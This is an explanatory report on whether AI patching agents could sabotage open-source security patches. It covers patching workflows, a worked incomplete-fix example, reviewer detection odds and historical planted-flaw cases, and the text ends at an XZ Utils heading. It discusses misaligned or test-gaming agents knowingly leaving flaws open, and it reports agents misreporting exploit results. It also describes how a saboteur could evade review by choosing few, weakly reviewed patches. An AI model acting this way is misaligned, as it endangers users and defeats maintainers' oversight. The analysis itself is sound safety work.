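# Sabotage risk in security patches written by AI agents

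## How AI agents write security patches, and what would count as sabotage

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. A security patch is a change to the source code meant to remove a vulnerability. Programmers have long written these patches by hand, but since 2025 several companies have also run patching agents, which are AI systems that write, test and submit them with little human direction.

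Many of those patches go to open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, copy and reuse. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the company's page on its security program, estimates that 70–90% of modern software relies on open-source code, and small teams with little money run many of these projects. The team members with authority to merge changes, which means accepting them into the project's official code, are called maintainers. Merged changes can then spread to phones, servers and programs whose owners have never heard of the project.

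Sabotage here means that whoever writes a change, human or AI, deliberately weakens the software while appearing to help. A patching agent could, for example, add a backdoor, which is a weakness planted to give someone access later, or deliberately fix only part of the original vulnerability. Whether an agent could get such a change accepted depends on the steps between a bug report and an installed update, and on who reviews the code along the way.

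### From report to release

Work on a fix starts with a report from a user, a security researcher, an AI model that has scanned the source code, or a fuzzer (a program that feeds malformed input to other software until something crashes). Google's OSS-Fuzz service has run fuzzers against open-source projects since 2016 and has found tens of thousands of bugs (Kilian and Ingram, *From Finding to Fixing*, 2026). Whoever finds the flaw normally tells the maintainers privately. Under the usual terms, described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the details stay secret for 90 days or, if a patch appears within that time, for about 45 days after the patch, so that users can update before attackers learn what to look for.

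Next, someone has to show that the flaw is real, usually with an exploit test, which is an input or program that triggers the vulnerability. Developers run the test again after the repair, and the patch passes if the fault no longer occurs. CodeMender, a patching agent from Google DeepMind, builds and runs its own exploit code in an isolated environment before it attempts a fix, according to Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*.

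The line where a program crashes is often not the line that contains the mistake, so the agent then has to find the root cause. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a case in which the crash report pointed to a heap buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory. The mistake was in how the program kept track of nested elements while reading an XML file. The agent found it using a debugger and a code search tool, and its final patch changed only a few lines. A patch at the crash site might well have stopped that one crash without fixing the mistake.

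To draft a patch, OpenAI's model is given the relevant source code and advice on good patches. In TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, the company says it advises the model to run static checks, which examine code without executing it, and to follow the conventions of the surrounding code. The model is also advised to search for the same mistake elsewhere, known as variant analysis, to make sure the patch is complete.

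Testing is largely automatic. Kilian and Ingram explain that before Google offers a patch to an OSS-Fuzz project, it confirms in an isolated environment that the code compiles, the original crash no longer happens and the functionality tests still pass. CodeMender also has a language model compare the old and new code for regressions, meaning working features that the change broke. These checks cover the reported flaw and the project's existing behavior, so they could all miss a new weakness unless another tool checked for it. Some systems include such a tool. In Help Net Security's interview *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, GitHub vice president Marcelo Oliveira describes an agent that re-runs the company's flaw-detection engines on its own fixes, and CodeMender's toolkit includes fuzzing and static analysis.

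Then a reviewer, either a person or an AI model, reads the change. Review quality is measured by the detection rate, which is the share of flawed patches that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound patches that the reviewer flags. Both rates are needed because a reviewer who flagged everything would catch every flawed patch but also block every sound one. A trusted reviewer is a model that its operators judge very unlikely to commit sabotage, usually because it is weaker or because they understand it better. An untrusted reviewer is a model capable enough that its operators can't assume it will cooperate, and it is often a copy of the model that wrote the patch.

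After review, a maintainer merges the patch or sends it back. For the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system in Android phones and much of the cloud, several people handle a security fix before that decision. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that for crashes found by an AI model, a person first confirms that the problem is real. The kernel's security team then assesses it, produces a candidate fix and guides the patch through the kernel's ordinary process.

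A merged patch protects users only after the project publishes a release and they install it. Many users get their software from a distribution instead, an organization such as Ubuntu that packages many programs to work together. Distributions keep old versions in service for years, so someone has to copy the patch into each of them, which developers call backporting. The patch may need changes to fit the older code. LinuxBot's *Ubuntu Security Update USN-8499-1* reposts a notice that covers only Ubuntu's kernel package for Xilinx hardware. The flaws it addresses include two well-known ones from 2026, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag.

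Secrecy complicates this stage. Techzine reports that the kernel's security team quietly patched Copy Fail before distributions learned of it through their mailing list. The discoverer of Dirty Frag later had to publish in a hurry because a third party had worked out what a silent patch was for. Attackers can study a patch once it is public, so distributions have good reason to copy it quickly and little time to read it again.

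### One bug, two fixes

Imagine a program that opens image files. Each file may contain a title, and the program keeps 64 bytes of memory for it. The file format allows a plain title or a compressed one, and both end up in the same function:

```c
int store_title(struct image *img, const char *text, size_t length)
{
    memcpy(img->title, text, length);   /* img->title has room for 64 bytes */
    img->title_length = length;
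    return OK;
}

int read_plain_title(...)      { ... return store_title(img, text, length); }
int read_compressed_title(...) { ... return store_title(img, text, length); }
```

`memcpy` copies `length` bytes, a number taken from the file, and the program never checks whether that many bytes fit in the 64-byte space. A file with a 5,000-byte title makes the program write 4,936 bytes past the end of the space, overwriting whatever is stored next in memory. Someone who chooses those bytes carefully can sometimes take control of the program. The maintainers receive a report with an exploit test, which is a file with a plain 5,000-byte title.

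A complete fix adds one check at the top of `store_title`:

```c
    if (length > sizeof img->title)
        return ERROR;
```

Every code path to the copy now goes through the check. An incomplete fix puts the same two lines in `read_plain_title`, just before the call. The lines are correct there and fix the reported bug.

| Version of the program | Ordinary image | Plain title, 5,000 bytes (the exploit test) | Compressed title, 5,000 bytes once unpacked |
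|---|---|---|---|
| Original | opens | overflows | overflows |
| Complete fix | opens | rejects the file | rejects the file |
| Incomplete fix | opens | rejects the file | overflows |

The automatic tests cover only the first two columns of results, where the two fixes look the same. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines sees a sensible check. To find the fault, the reviewer has to look at what else calls `store_title`, or somebody has to write another exploit test with a compressed title.

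Real programs contain flaws like this. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of vulnerabilities lists a memory overflow in the office suite LibreOffice, which put no limit on a length field inside PDF files. In another LibreOffice entry, the limit was twice the size of the array it guarded. In the mapping program MapServer, a check used the wrong counter. The presence of a length check is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe. An incomplete fix doesn't imply malice, either. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, found that two leading models often repaired only some of the vulnerable paths, or added guards that passed the tests without fixing the root cause.

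### Error, compromise and misalignment

If a patching agent submits the incomplete fix, it most likely did so by mistake, because it saw the exploit test pass and stopped there. That would not be sabotage, because nobody wanted the compressed path open.

The agent might instead be compromised, with an outsider steering it through its inputs, its training data or stolen credentials. Patching agents read a lot of text from strangers, especially bug reports, so the outsider doesn't have to work for the company that runs the agent. In this case the agent wrote the code, but it was the outsider who wanted the compressed path left open.

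A misaligned agent pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and it could sabotage a patch without any outsider's involvement. Its aims could be ambitious or trivial. For example, an agent that learned in training to care only about passing tests might recognize that the flaw remains and submit the patch anyway to finish the task. This is a borderline case of sabotage because the agent gains nothing from the flaw itself, but it arguably counts. The agent acts knowingly, and closing the report while the flaw remains leaves users worse off than keeping it open, because everyone stops looking into it.

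All of these agents could submit the same two lines in the same function. A reviewer can find that the compressed path is open and reject the patch for that reason without learning why the agent left it open. Evidence of the cause lies outside the patch, in what the agent read before writing it, the log of its reasoning and commands, who held its credentials, and whether its other patches leave gaps that would suit the same attacker. Even a blatant backdoor, such as a secret password in the code, would rule out little except an honest mistake, because it could come from an outsider or from the agent's own aims.

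The agent's own account of its work is weak evidence too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes an early run of a system that OpenAI built to find and demonstrate flaws in the Linux kernel. The agents claimed to have taken full control of a test machine 200 times. Human reviewers found that 20 of these successes had used a different flaw from the one OpenAI had set, so one report in ten was wrong on a basic point. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check. Nothing in the episode suggests that the agents meant to mislead.

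The distinction matters most to the people who have to respond. After an error, a maintainer corrects the patch and adds a test for compressed titles. After a compromise, the agent's operator has to find out how the outsider got in and re-examine everything the agent has written since the break-in. If the model were misaligned, every patch it wrote would be suspect, including those its copies wrote for other companies, because the copies share whatever aims training gave them.

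### Who runs patching agents, and who signs off

AI models' ability to find security flaws has grown faster than people's capacity to fix them. *Introducing Patch the Planet*, by Trail of Bits, a security firm that works with OpenAI, says that confirming a flaw, rating its severity and writing a patch that a maintainer will accept takes more effort than finding it. Companies divide these later steps among agents, their own staff and maintainers in quite different ways.

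Popa and Flynn reported that, by October 2025, six months of work on CodeMender had added 72 security fixes to the official code of open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. In July 2026 Google opened a preview to customers, whose own developers must approve each patch before it enters their code. The same month, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. Projects in that service now automatically receive patches for memory flaws in C and C++ code, unless they opt out or restrict AI-written contributions. Google engineers review these patches first, but Kilian and Ingram call this a "temporary measure" for the beta phase. If Google ends that review without replacing it, the project's maintainer will be the first person to look at the code.

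Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is mainly an effort to find flaws. Anthropic and about 50 partner organizations started by searching important software with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Outside security firms reproduce some of the open-source findings, reassess their severity and write the reports. Other findings go to maintainers without that check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. Maintainers generally design the fixes, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

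*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the totals for May 22, 2026, when Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities across 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. "Disclosed" here means reported to maintainers but not to the public. By November 2, Anthropic's dashboard showed 5,087 reports across 680 projects and 629 patches, so the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower outside count by Patrick Garrity of the company VulnCheck, who found only 217 fixed vulnerabilities after seven months. The counts may differ partly because Anthropic withholds details of a flaw until its disclosure window has closed.

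None of these figures measures how many patches an AI wrote. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched if a patch landed after the report went out, whoever wrote it. Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own code and proposes fixes, is a better guide to AI authorship. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over twenty times the open-source total at the same date. Anthropic attributes the difference to these companies repairing their own code and not having to wait for volunteers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the tool submits its changes for human review and does not apply them itself.

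Most AI-written security patches may well end up in private code, where independent researchers can't see them. That code certainly contains many flaws. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, while Anthropic's own open-source scanning found 5,500 between April and October.

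OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June 2026 to give maintainers fixes as well as findings. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), an engagement begins with a conversation about what the project needs. Trail of Bits engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models, check every security issue by hand before it reaches the maintainer, and develop patches. Maintainers decide which changes to merge. In the first week, the engineers opened 64 pull requests, or proposed changes, and maintainers merged 37. Trail of Bits' latest count is 72 codebases, 2,055 issues and 679 patches. Maintainers have merged 472 of those patches, and the other 207 remain open. (OpenAI's Daybreak page gives 661 patches and 458 merged, probably from an older snapshot.) People and models share authorship of the changes, and not every change is a security patch. The first week's merges included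 new tests and build tools. The maintainers of the networking library aiohttp wrote all eight fixes themselves, within hours of the private report.

OpenAI automated more of the work that October. Its post *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, 2026, describes a single run that generated patches for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities at a cost of $1.2 million. Each flaw would let someone with a limited account take full control of the machine. According to Help Net Security, one group of agents narrowed more than 40 million lines of code to the 7% that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. Another group found 2,308 possible bugs there in 12 hours. Other agents then reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated virtual machines and built working attacks from the most promising.

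OpenAI's security researchers review every patch before it goes to the kernel's maintainers. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) describes the patches as proposals for the maintainers to judge. When the ten days of scanning and analysis ended, the official kernel already had fixes for 61 of the flaws, and patches for 43 more were in preparation. OpenAI has sent hundreds of reports and patches so far, starting with the most serious.

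TechSpot (2026) reports that each Linux kernel release now fixes nearly 2,000 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, up from roughly 500 for several years. In November, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel, said that AI fixes had driven much of one test release. Most of the changes in that release were one or two lines long (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*), about the size of either fix to the image program.

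GitHub offers Agentic Autofix to organizations that want to clear old security alerts. GitHub reports that an earlier version, which only suggested fixes, helped customers clear their backlogs four times faster than people working alone. When the interviewer asked who is responsible for a patch that closes one flaw and opens another, Oliveira said that GitHub is accountable for the quality of its suggestions and that customers decide what to merge. On the prospect of 2,000 pull requests overnight, Oliveira said that GitHub groups fixes into campaigns and lets the customer set the pace.

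In each of these programs a person approves the patch before it enters the official code, but who reviews it varies. The company's engineers and a maintainer both review patches from Patch the Planet and, for now, from CodeMender's work on open-source projects. For GitHub, Claude Security and the CodeMender preview, the only human review the companies describe is by the customer's own developers. Approval can take as little as one click. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an earlier OpenAI agent that attaches a patch to each finding "for human review and efficient, one-click patching".

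## Why a security patch is a place where sabotage could pay, and how the odds work out

A saboteur could weaken software through any change to it, but security patches have some advantages. They alter code that attackers already care about, few people see them before release, maintainers hurry to merge them, and other projects copy them.

### Sensitive code, few readers, many copies

A security patch changes the code that contained the vulnerability, which often handles untrusted data or controls who may do what. Flaws that AI finds are especially likely to be serious. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers, studied vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), half of those that an AI had probably discovered allowed remote code execution, which lets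 an attacker run programs on a victim's machine from elsewhere, compared with 26% of the others. GTIG thinks the gap is largely because research programs point their agents at infrastructure and at the boundaries around privileged code. Patches for the flaws found there have to change that same code.

The details of a security flaw usually stay secret until a fix is out, so only a handful of people may read the fix beforehand. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* acknowledges that a small closed group is less likely to produce the best fix, partly because it can do less testing. Secrecy can also remove automatic checks. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, lets maintainers prepare a fix in a temporary private copy of the project. GitHub's *Collaborating in a temporary private fork to resolve a repository security vulnerability* explains that the usual automated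 tests and scans do not run there, so that the flaw stays confidential. GitHub also doesn't enforce the project's protection rules, which can include approval by a second person, when a maintainer merges the fix. Maintainers can still run the tests on their own machines and ask a colleague to look at the fix, but they don't have to.

In their documentation, the kernel's developers tell reporters to treat any bug found with AI help as public, because several researchers tend to find the same bug, often on the same day. More people can then read the fix, but they have less time to do so before it is released, because the kernel team releases fixes for publicly known bugs immediately. It may hold back other fixes for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

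When developers copy a security patch to other versions or projects, the copies may well inherit any hidden gap in the original. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, examined 25,113 catalogued vulnerabilities with open-source patches and found 1,646 that had more than one patch on record. In about half of these, 830, developers had to fix several versions or projects separately. The copies often differed considerably from the original, so they contained new code that somebody had to check. In 60 cases the last copy came more than a month after the first patch. Correcting an inherited gap would mean patching the same versions and projects again, which could also be slow.

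Honest mistakes would also give a saboteur cover. Of the vulnerabilities that Qi and colleagues examined, 641 (about 2.6%) had an incomplete first fix and 119 (about 0.5%) had a fix that introduced a new bug. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that put the incomplete share at 12%. These figures exclude bad fixes that nobody has noticed. Qi and colleagues also found that founders, core developers or early collaborators had committed almost all the first patches that created a new vulnerability.

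### The pressure for speed

In November 2026 GTIG reported the first case it had seen of attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws with no human involved. The software, exploit_agent, was on a server left open to the internet. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, the system compared popular web applications before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, wrote an attack and used it against sites still running the old version. The server also held data stolen from victims.

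Published patches have always helped attackers, because the changed lines tend to show where the flaw is. Comparing the old and new code used to be slow work for skilled people. An AI model can do it quickly, and it mainly has to read the two versions and the notes on what changed, which is far less than it would have to read to find an unknown flaw.

Two flaws in PaperCut's print management software show how quickly exploits can follow disclosure. Attackers were already using the flaws in late August 2026. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure, and that four days after disclosure a campaign thought to have relied on AI was hitting hundreds of organizations. In October, an early copy of a fix for the programming language PHP and a video of an attack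 were public before the official release, so attackers could study the fix before most users could install it. India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, now asks organizations to fix flaws that attackers are exploiting on internet-facing systems "within 12 hours where feasible".

The evidence for fully automatic attacks is still thin, since it comes from one system aimed at web applications. Google also sells defenses against such attacks, and its post *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* recommends a package that includes CodeMender. According to Hindustan Times, attackers have had trouble with the tools too, because the tools create traffic that investigators can spot and language models sometimes make up targets. But the PaperCut exploits didn't depend on full autonomy, and a few days is little time to install a patch, let alone study it.

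Maintainers have to worry that someone else will find the same flaw while they are still reviewing the fix. Once the patch is published, users have every reason to install it before reading it. For nearly all of them that is the right choice, because they know the flaw is dangerous and can only speculate about sabotage. But a sabotaged patch would then reach many machines before anyone outside the project had looked at it closely.

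### What passing the tests can show

According to the Linux kernel's documentation, developers need to be able to reproduce a problem before they will consider a fix effective. That rule is sensible, but an exploit test tries only one input, and a patch can pass it while containing a weakness that some untested input would trigger. A function that reads eight bytes has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take roughly 585 years. Fuzzers find many accidental flaws by trying well-chosen inputs, but an author who has read the tests knows which inputs they leave out.

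Qi and colleagues describe an honest mistake in a patch to XFS, a file system in the Linux kernel. The kernel read a count from the disk without checking that it was reasonable, and the first patch rejected any count above a maximum. But the kernel stored the count as a signed number, so a very large value could appear negative and pass the check. The complete fix, 18 days later, changed the variable's type. A test with a count slightly over the maximum would have passed after the first patch.

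Static checks can cover many inputs at once, but they also have a limit, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. Under Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain behavior when run and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behavior. This applies, for example, to whether any input can make a program write outside its memory.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect overflow checker and wanted to know whether a program P stops. They could write a new program that runs P inside a safe simulator and then, if P finishes, overflows on purpose. The new program overflows only if P stops, so the checker's answer would show whether P stops. No algorithm can do this for every P, so a perfect overflow checker can't exist.

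It follows that any automatic reviewer that gives a verdict on every program must sometimes miss a flaw or raise a false alarm. The theorem doesn't put any particular patch beyond checking. For the image program, someone could prove that the complete fix stops the overflow. A tool can also avoid wrong answers by sometimes answering "don't know", or it can accept only code that it can prove safe and reject some sound code along the way. Programmers can make this easier by using a restricted language or by supplying a proof with the code for a computer to check. (Even then the proof may cover only the source code, and Ken Thompson pointed out in 1984 that a compiler could add a backdoor afterwards.)

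Rice's theorem strictly applies only to idealized computers with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, but far too many to check one by one. The theorem limits the search for honest mistakes as much as the search for planted ones.

### Reasons to think it would not pay

The software that patching agents work on already has many flaws that nobody planted. OpenAI's run found 948 serious ones in the Linux kernel alone. Across all software, monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. GTIG saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed during the year. On these numbers, one more flaw hardly changes the danger to users. An outsider who wants to break in can look for an existing flaw, or wait for a patch and attack users who haven't installed it, without having to compromise an agent.

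That argument is strong for an average flaw but weaker for a planted one, because whoever planted it knows where it is and can choose a program that matters. An outsider who planted one would presumably intend to use it. If AI scanners remove the old flaws from important projects, a private way in will also become harder to find and more valuable. The benefit to a misaligned agent without an accomplice is less obvious, because the agent or a copy of it would later need to be in a position to use the flaw.

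The value of a planted flaw also depends on how long it goes undetected. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a GitHub report on open-source security, estimated that vulnerabilities typically go undetected for about four years, though it acknowledged that its method probably overstates the figure. In *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, Lohn (2018) used 87 versions of Firefox, Linux and the system library glibc to estimate how likely people are to come across a flaw as code changes between versions. Lohn assumed that people find a well-disguised flaw only if they examine those exact lines, and an obvious one if they look at any part of the same file. This approach made sense when people mostly read code they were about to change. Agents can now search the most exposed parts of the Linux kernel in half a day, so planted flaws probably won't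 last as long as these older studies suggest.

Patches also attract more scrutiny than most code. In December 2025, about a week after a critical fix to React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites, the React team announced that researchers trying to bypass the fix had found two more vulnerabilities (React, 2025). The team's first repair for one of these was incomplete, which the team discovered on the day it published the repair. The team says such follow-up discoveries are common after a critical flaw.

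Something similar happened to the Linux kernel in May 2026, when a patch for one of the Dirty Frag flaws accidentally opened another way to take control of a machine. William Bowling of the security firm Zellic found the new flaw, Fragnesia, with help from the company's AI auditing tool, according to Help Net Security's *Fragnesia*. Hyunwoo Kim, who had discovered Dirty Frag, estimated that it had been open for about nine days, in an analysis quoted in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026).

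Those were famous vulnerabilities, and researchers can't give the same attention to 10,000 a month. By 2022, Liu and colleagues had collected 26 incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel. Most came to light after 50 to 200 days, and one, a spelling error, lasted 1,564 days. Qi and colleagues found much faster corrections. Where they could date the patches, developers had corrected about 65% of incomplete fixes within a day. But they counted corrections listed in the same catalogue entry as the original fix, which probably favors quick ones. Neither sample includes gaps that are still open.

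Attackers also read patches, now with AI. An AI system that compares the code before and after a fix could notice that the fix is incomplete. A saboteur who wanted to keep the flaw private would then fail, and users would face more attackers than the saboteur had planned for.

A saboteur's greatest risk may be that one proven case would give the operator reason to search everything the agent has submitted. Some projects keep records that would help with this search. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires an "Assisted-by" tag on AI-assisted patches, but its example gives no model name, so the tag alone wouldn't separate one agent's work from another's. At half an hour per patch, reviewing 10,000 patches would take 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. The search would also start only if someone recognized the first case as sabotage.

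### Working the odds

Suppose that agents write 10,000 patches and that 5 of them contain sabotage. The reviewer has a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the quantities fit together:

- The reviewer flags 5 × 0.60 = 3 of the sabotaged patches and misses 2.
- The reviewer also flags 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200 sound patches, which makes about 203 flags in total.
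- At half an hour per flag, someone needs about 100 hours to follow them up.
- The chance of missing all five is 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 99%.

For 10,000 patches, 100 hours of review is modest. The work would be dull, since only about one flag in 68 would turn out to be sabotage, and a reviewer who has cleared 60 false alarms in a row may not give the next flag a full half hour.

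A second reviewer with the same detection rate helps most if the two miss different things. If their misses are independent, both miss a sabotaged patch 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. But if the second reviewer misses 80% of what the first one misses, both miss it 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Two copies of one model might well share that many misses, and even different models tend to make some of the same errors.

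| | One reviewer | Two, independent | Two, sharing 80% of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sabotaged patches missed | 40% | 16% | 32% |
| Average number missed, out of 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Chance of catching at least one | 99% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Chance that at least one gets through | 92% | 58% | 85% |

If a flag from either reviewer starts a follow-up, and their false alarms are also independent, the extra protection raises the number of flags to about 400 and the work to 200 hours.

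The last two rows of the table can both be true because, over five attempts, the reviewer will usually catch some sabotaged patches and miss others. The 99% chance of catching at least one is reassuring for someone who mainly wants to know whether an agent is sabotaging patches. The 92% chance that at least one gets through matters more if a single success would be enough for serious harm, such as a backdoor in software that runs on millions of servers. To bring that chance down to 5%, review would have to catch about 99% of sabotaged patches. Five reviewers who each catch 60% would just about reach that rate if their misses were independent. If some patches fooled all of them, adding more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't help with those.

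The 99% figure assumes that the five catches are independent. An agent that always hides the same kind of weakness might fool the reviewer every time or never. In that extreme case, the chance of catching at least one sabotaged patch falls to 60%, no matter how many the agent submits.

It also depends on there being five attempts. The reviewer has a 40% chance of missing a single sabotaged patch, and a 16% chance of missing both if there are two. An agent that wanted to avoid discovery would therefore do better to sabotage few patches and to choose ones where it expected weak review. Against such an agent, the 60% detection rate would be too optimistic if it came from tests on ordinary mistakes.

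The model also assumes that the other 9,995 patches are sound, which is optimistic. If 2.6% of patches are incomplete through honest error, as Qi and colleagues' count suggests, the reviewer flags about 150 of those too, and the total rises to roughly 350. At the 12% that Liu and colleagues cite, the total is about 900, or 450 hours of work. The three sabotaged patches would then be among hundreds with real and often similar faults. A busy maintainer might correct them all without asking why any of them was wrong. Users of those three patches would be safe, but nobody would search the rest of the agent's work. If the follow-up recognized only half of the flagged sabotage, the chance of identifying at least one sabotaged patch would fall from 99% to 83%.

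Recognizing sabotage matters because it can stop later attempts. Suppose that the reviewer reads the patches one at a time, and that the operator shuts the agent down at the first proven case. Sabotage then gets through only if the reviewer misses the first attempt, so the chance that any attempt succeeds drops from 92% to 40%, and the average number of successes from 2 to about 0.7. With two independent reviewers, the chance that any attempt succeeds is 16%.

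Maintainers could protect users better by holding all 10,000 patches until the review and follow-up had finished. They would then have a 99% chance of learning about the sabotage before any of it reached users, assuming it was recognized during the follow-up, and could recheck the whole batch before releasing anything. But users would have to do without thousands of sound repairs while they waited, and attackers would continue using their own AI tools to look for the flaws those repairs fix.

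## Recorded cases of planted flaws and of bad AI patches that were merged

Those calculations used invented rates, and there are too few real cases to measure the actual rates. The discovered cases do show who had a chance to stop a bad change and how it was detected. Three involve humans: an intruder who altered a copy of the Linux kernel in 2003, researchers who sent flawed patches to the kernel's maintainers in 2020, and a maintainer who put a backdoor into the compression software XZ Utils in 2024. The closest case involving AI came in 2026, when an agent using a contributor's account at Fedora, a Linux distribution, persuaded maintainers to merge an incorrect fix.

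### The Linux kernel in 2003

In 2003, Linux developers kept the master copy of the kernel's source code in a system called BitKeeper. Some of them disliked BitKeeper, so there was also a public copy in an older system, CVS. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) explains that every change in the master copy came with a pointer to the record of its approval. On November 5, Larry McVoy, whose company BitMover made BitKeeper, noticed a change in the CVS copy that had no such pointer. Someone had apparently broken into the server and added two lines to the kernel.

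The lines gave full control of the machine to any program that made a certain kind of invalid request, but they looked like a routine error check. They differed from a harmless check by a single character, which McVoy missed at first. When McVoy (2003) first reported the change in *BK2CVS problem*, he called it "not a big deal" and didn't include the lines. Another developer asked to see them out of curiosity. Within half an hour of McVoy posting them, two readers had recognized a backdoor.

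Nobody reviewed this change before it went in, because the intruder had bypassed the approval process. An automatic nightly comparison between BitMover's internal copy and the public one caught it. In a follow-up that evening, McVoy wrote that the company had found and corrected the problem in less than 24 hours. When a commenter on LWN credited open source's "hundreds of eyeballs", McVoy, posting as lm (2003) in *One attempt thwarted*, called that nonsense, since hundreds of people could have noticed the change and didn't. McVoy attributed the catch to BitMover training its engineers to be paranoid.

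Developers disagreed about how far the backdoor could have spread. Linus Torvalds said it could not have reached an official release, because the people who merged code into the master copy didn't work from the CVS copy. McVoy thought a CVS user might have submitted a patch that included the backdoor. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, thought a distribution might have built its kernel from the CVS copy. In the same discussion, Ts'o raised the similar risk of a patch that is presented as a bug fix but opens a security hole.

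The nightly comparison would not have caught a patch like that, because the patch would have gone through the approval process and both copies would have matched. It would not catch a bad patch from an AI agent either, since agents' changes also go through the approval process. Nobody ever identified the 2003 intruder.

### The Minnesota patches

In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent kernel maintainers the kind of patch that Ts'o had worried about: small changes that appeared to fix something but were meant to add a flaw. They called these "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a project's code). According to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, which relays LWN's coverage, they sent five patches from two accounts with false identities.

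Only three of the five patches were flawed. LWN reported that one of the others was an ordinary fix the researchers had sent from the wrong account, and that the other was meant to contain a flaw but was botched and turned out to be valid. Maintainers accepted none of the three flawed patches, though not always because they had spotted the flaw. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* also reports that none of the buggy code reached the official kernel.

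This is the best result for ordinary review in any of the four cases, but three patches are a very small sample. Reviewers who stopped only half of such patches would still stop three in a row one time in eight. The maintainers also rejected the patches as bad without learning that anyone was trying to deceive them. The researchers revealed the deception in February 2021, in a paper about the experiment.

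The row that followed started with patches from a separate Minnesota project, which was meant to automatically identify bugs introduced by other patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. By then the maintainers were suspicious of anything from the university. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, banned its contributions. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which represents kernel developers, asked the researchers to disclose every deliberately flawed patch and withdraw the paper. The researchers apologized and withdrew the paper.

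The maintainers then had to decide what to do about the university's older patches. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports nearly 400 bug-fix patches since 2018, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* says the board and other developers rechecked 435 commits. An early statement from the board, quoted in Corbet's *A statement on the UMN mess* (2021), said that the vast majority of the patches seemed to be in good faith. The full review found that most were also correct, but 39 of them, about 9%, were wrong and still needed fixing. These were apparently honest mistakes that had got through the normal process, and the developers found them only because they had another reason to look.

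Even this search missed four patches, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), which otherwise accepted the board's findings. A visiting student had sent them from a personal email address that wasn't on the board's list. The university could point this out because it was cooperating and knew who its researchers were. Maintainers rechecking an anonymous saboteur's patches would have no such help. A company that runs a patching agent should be better able to find every patch, since it can log each one as the agent submits it.

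The board recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide to good practice for researchers who study the kernel community (LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*). Internal review would help against careless researchers, but it would help less against dishonest ones if their own colleagues did the reviewing. A company that has one copy of a model check another copy's patches faces much the same problem.

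### XZ Utils

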